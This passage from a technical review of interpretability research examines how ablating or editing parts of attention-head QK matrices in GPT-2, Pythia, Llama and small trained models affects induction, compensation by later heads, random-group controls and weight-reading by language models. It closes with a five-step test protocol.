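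The first three methods can also push a head by very different amounts, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let a be how strongly a component writes in some direction on the original prompt, a′ the same for its partner, and m the midpoint between the two. Replacing the component's value with v then gives a dose of

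dose(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 changes nothing, −1 gives the component its value from the partner prompt, and 0 removes the difference between the two answers. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 3, so m is 4. Zero ablation then gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4. This pushes the model towards the second answer four times as hard as the value from the partner prompt would, rather than just removing the evidence for the first answer.

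Mean ablation usually gives a value near 0 on average, but the value varies between prompts. For heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of GPT-2's name movers, it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% and 8% of prompt pairs, respectively.

### Removing half of M in GPT-2

Li edited GPT-2's 144 heads one at a time, keeping only the symmetric or only the antisymmetric part of M, and measured the loss on held-out text. The increases in loss from removing the symmetric part summed to 2.60 over all heads, compared with 0.39 for the antisymmetric part. Removing the antisymmetric part from a single head never raised the loss by more than 0.02. The gap may be partly due to size, since Jamil and Kapadia found that the symmetric part of the scores is usually larger.

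The antisymmetric part was essential in one head when Li switched to a task that requires induction. Removing it from head 5.1, an induction head, raised the loss on that task from 0.21 to 1.77. The next largest effect, a rise of about 0.1, came from head 4.11, the previous-token head that feeds GPT-2's induction heads. Head 5.1's heavy dependence on the antisymmetric part is surprising because induction heads in GPT-2 tend to have a fairly symmetric M.

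None of the summary numbers (dir_frac, D_head and the size of the antisymmetric part) predicted which heads depend on their antisymmetric part. None had a correlation above about 0.1 with the effect of removing it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removal has almost no effect on nearly all heads, so the correlations mostly reflect negligible differences.

The three known induction heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, all have their strongest key-side connection to head 4.11. But the same edit to heads 5.5 and 6.9 raised the induction loss by only 0.03, so neither a head's type nor its main input explains why editing head 5.1 had a larger effect.

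### Removing direction from RoPE

In a RoPE model, M is only the QK matrix for distance zero, so Li needed a different edit. Each plane's contribution to the score splits in two:

|q| |k| cos(ωd + φ) = |q| |k| cos φ cos(ωd) − |q| |k| sin φ sin(ωd)

The first part is the same for a key d places back as for an identical key d places ahead. The second part has opposite signs in the two cases, so only it depends on whether the key is behind or ahead. Li set the second part to zero in every plane of a head, one head at a time.

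Removing the second part makes it harder for a head to give distance one the highest score, because every plane's wave then has a peak or a trough at distance zero. This is true even though the causal mask hides later keys. In the earlier example of a head with two planes, the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 were 1.42, 2.00 and 1.42. After the edit they are 1.42, 1.06 and 0.25, so the highest score moves from the previous token to the current one.

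In all three RoPE models, the edit did the most damage to induction in one of the two strongest previous-token heads.

| Model | Head | Rank as previous-token head | Induction loss before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

If the most damaging head were random, the chance of this happening in all three models would be about 1 in 75 million. But the ranks come from recorded attention, so the result doesn't show that searching the weights alone would have found these heads. In Pythia-410m, the weights did identify the right head, since head 5.2 has the strongest connection to the keys of all three induction heads that Li examined.

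For between 92% and 99% of heads, alteration changed the induction loss by less than 0.01. These include the other heads that give more than half of their attention to the previous token. Li suggests that several heads share the work, so the model can do without any one of them. Some may also serve purposes that the induction task doesn't test. In either case, the label "previous-token head" can be correct without identifying the head that induction relies on.

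Altering Llama's strongest previous-token head, for example, had no effect. Li attributes this to the head being in the first layer, too early to feed induction. That explanation is doubtful, because the previous-token head in the two-layer model Elhage and colleagues studied was also in the first layer.

### What a model depends on, what it finds first and what it needs

These edits show what finished models depend on, but not whether the models could have learned the same skill another way. To find out, Li trained two-layer models with four heads per layer and penalised one kind of solution from the start. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token followed which, with 10% noise. The models therefore couldn't memorise the rule and had to look back at what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

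Li trained five models per condition and counted the steps until they had learned the task.

| Position scheme | Constraint | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned vectors | none | 600 |
| Learned vectors | symmetric M | 1,740 |
| RoPE | none | 940 |
| RoPE | no directional part | about 1,300 |
| RoPE | symmetric M | about 1,560 |

Every constrained model eventually did as well as the unconstrained ones. With the directional part of RoPE penalised almost to zero, the models still formed a previous-token head. Its score curve was built only from the cosine terms and had a different shape, but it still peaked at the previous token. A suitable mix of positive and negative cosine terms can produce this peak, although the heads in Pythia and Llama didn't have such a mix when Li edited them.

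Requiring M to be symmetric had a different effect in RoPE models. Their previous-token heads kept the directional part, which M doesn't contain, and had the same score curve as in unconstrained models. A RoPE head with a nearly symmetric M can therefore still distinguish strongly between earlier and later keys, and dir_frac alone isn't enough to rule this out.

With either position scheme, all five runs with a symmetric M took longer than all five unconstrained runs. The delay was largest for learned position vectors, which surprised Li. Without the constraint, these small models learned an antisymmetric solution, whereas the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have more symmetric matrices. Li notes that the large models trained on about a thousand times more data. The solution a model learns first may therefore differ from the one it has at the end of training.

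Li uses these results to distinguish three claims. A model depends on a part of a head if removing that part after training makes the model worse, as it did in Pythia-410m. A severe effect after ablation is evidence for this claim but not for the other two. Training prefers a solution if it finds that solution sooner than the alternatives, as the delays show. A part is necessary only if no model can learn the task without it, and in the small models neither an asymmetric M nor RoPE's directional part was necessary.

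The argument against necessity also has limits. Finding one alternative shows that a part isn't necessary for this task in this kind of model, but the task is artificial, and the models have eight heads and no MLP layers. A language model that has to learn thousands of skills at once might get worse at some of them if it couldn't use a whole class of solutions.

### Why removing an important head may change little

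A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other heads may compensate for the altered one. When researchers removed GPT-2's name movers, other heads in the same and later layers seemed to perform part of their function, so some are called backup name movers. Later studies found similar compensation in other models, and the most systematic one concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

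Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation exists before researchers remove a head. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later head responds to that output by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If a researcher removes the first head, the later head no longer has that output to respond to, so its contribution rises from −1 to 0 and the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The later head is following the same rule as before, although the change in its contribution looks like a response to the removal.

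This account makes a testable prediction. If the later component always opposes the earlier one in proportion, its contribution to the answer should follow a straight line as the dose changes:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

A component that opposes the earlier one has a negative slope γ, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A backup that switches on only after a loss would instead show no change until the dose passed some threshold.

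They tested this in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. The components were mostly single MLP neurons. Of the 81 components that the altered neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This fits a gradual response better than a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might predict the intermediate doses as well.

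In GPT-2, Ahmad and colleagues altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten heads of the known circuit in the last two layers. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Removing the difference in the name movers' signal therefore raises head 10.7's contribution to the correct name by about 0.89 logits, which hides part of the damage. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict.

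### Can weights predict compensation?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the strength of each head's response from weights. They measured how well the two name movers' output lines up with what each of the ten later heads reads, separately for queries, keys and values. For queries, this measure is the composition score described earlier. They then compared these alignments with the size of the slopes.

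| What the later head reads the output into | Spearman correlation with size of slope |
| --- | --- |
| Queries | +0.82 |
| Keys | −0.25 |
| Values | −0.26 |

The query result makes sense if the name movers' output affects where the later heads attend. It is also an example of a static measure that predicts the result of an intervention, not just an attention pattern. But the slopes measure contributions to the answer, so the claim that the later heads' attention shifts is an inference from the weights.

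With only ten heads, the correlation of +0.82 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. Three of the ten slopes are indistinguishable from zero, so their ranks are partly due to chance. Testing queries, keys and values gives three chances to find a high correlation, but the p-value is still 0.017 after correcting for this. Leaving out head 11.10 raises the correlation to 0.92. Ahmad and colleagues left it out because it responds to the name movers mainly through head 10.7, but they found this by studying the same heads.

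They describe the result as a correspondence well above chance rather than a predictor, which seems right. The result covers one task and ten heads from two layers of one model, and earlier researchers had selected those heads for their role in the task. The alignment also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a head opposes the name movers or reinforces them.

A test that removes a head picked out by its weights should also measure the later heads. If the answer barely changes but several later heads' contributions rise, the removed head may matter more than the total effect suggests. Removing it together with its likely backups can then show whether they were compensating for its loss.

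### Comparing with random heads

Removing almost any group of heads changes a model's loss, so the size of the change is hard to interpret without a comparison. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compares each candidate group with five random groups of the same number of heads. The paper forms its candidate groups from recorded attention, not weights, by grouping heads that tend to focus sharply on the same texts. The same control works for any way of choosing heads, including by their weights.

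The table shows how much zero ablation changed the loss. The last column gives the average and standard deviation for the five random groups.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Candidate group | Random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B, induction task | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, induction task | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
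| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

Xu counts the first four groups as passing, though the second passes only weakly. The last group, the 22 heads in OLMoE, fails even though the clustering behind it had passed a careful statistical check. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the 22 heads improved its predictions, and the improvement was larger on texts outside the set in which Xu had found the group.

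The passes deserve some caution, because a candidate group no different from the random ones would still have a 1 in 6 chance of doing the most damage of the six. In the first test, OLMo could also barely do the task even before any heads were altered. It was right 1% of the time, and its loss of 9.47 was not far below the 10.8 it would get by giving 50,000 tokens equal probability.

Some of the effect of the OLMo and Pythia candidate groups for ordinary text may come from their position in the first few layers, where damage spreads to all later layers. Xu's general procedure doesn't control for this, because it draws the random heads from anywhere in the model. For the induction tests, Xu drew them from the same layers as the candidates.

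How much the heads appear to matter can depend on which outcome is measured. In Pythia on ordinary text, altering the heads raised the loss by only 0.05 but lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0. Xu infers that later layers made up for most of the damage, and recommends logits and accuracy as more reliable measures than loss. But for the loss to change so little, the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall, and a shift shared by all logits doesn't affect the model's predictions. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that these heads matter.

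Xu also repeated these tests earlier in training, with heads grouped by type. In two models, some heads came to attend to the first token, but removing them already damaged the model about 2 billion training tokens before that pattern appeared. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. So a head's importance and its attention pattern can develop at different times.

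### Heads that language models find in weights

Language models can now do some of this weight analysis themselves. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could read, repair and write the weights of other networks. According to Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Astra read attention heads but did not edit any. Given only the middle layers of three small character-level models, it listed exactly the heads that copy earlier text. Its best-known edit changed MLP weights and raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

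Kundu repeated the head test with Claude Opus 5.5 on three new models of 24 heads each. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the models, and it had neither their embeddings nor their output layers. Kundu had measured each head's attention on repeated random characters and found one clear induction head in each model. Claude named that head in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher induction score than every head it left out. It mostly used existing methods from this field, including eigenvalues and composition scores.

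Claude also named heads with weak induction scores, between 0.03 and 0.19, in two of the models. In the model trained on Python code, it never found the strongest previous-token head because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. Kundu checked the successful static predictions of a head's type only against recorded attention, so it would take an intervention to find out whether the models depend on the heads that Claude named.

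Kundu's attempt to repeat the Qwen edit shows why a successful edit doesn't identify the cause of a behaviour. Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%, similar to Astra's result, but it changed entirely different weights. It rescaled the output layer and adjusted the logits of two tokens that control when the model stops reasoning. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, adds that a helpful edit may come from search rather than from understanding the network.

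### A test protocol

A full test of a head picked out by its weights would have five steps.

1. **Predict from the weights.** Before recording any attention, write down where the head should attend, which later heads should use its output and which task should suffer if it stops attending there. For example, a head should attend one token back, feed a particular induction head and matter for repeated sequences.
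2. **Check the pattern on held-out text.** Use texts that played no part in choosing heads or cut-offs. Measure both the order of the keys and the amounts of attention, treat the sink separately, and check that the prediction beats the head's average pattern.
3. **Control for distance.** If the prediction is about content, compare keys at the same distance from the query. If it is about distance itself, use random tokens to remove the effect of content.
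4. **Intervene.** Edit the part of the QK matrix on which the prediction rests, and confirm that attention changes as expected before looking at the output. Then measure the task named in the first step, along with ordinary text to see whether the damage is specific. If little happens, repeat the edit with likely backups included.
5. **Compare with matched heads.** Make the same edit to heads in the same or neighbouring layers that have a similar attention pattern and write outputs of similar size, but that the weights did not pick out. With 19 such comparisons, the chosen head has a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage by luck.

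Li's work on Pythia-410m comes closest to this. Li read a connection between heads from the weights, recorded an attention pattern, edited the relevant part of the score, and found that the same edit barely affected other previous-token heads. But Li chose the head from its recorded attention and compared it with heads from all over the model, so the first and last steps still need a proper test.
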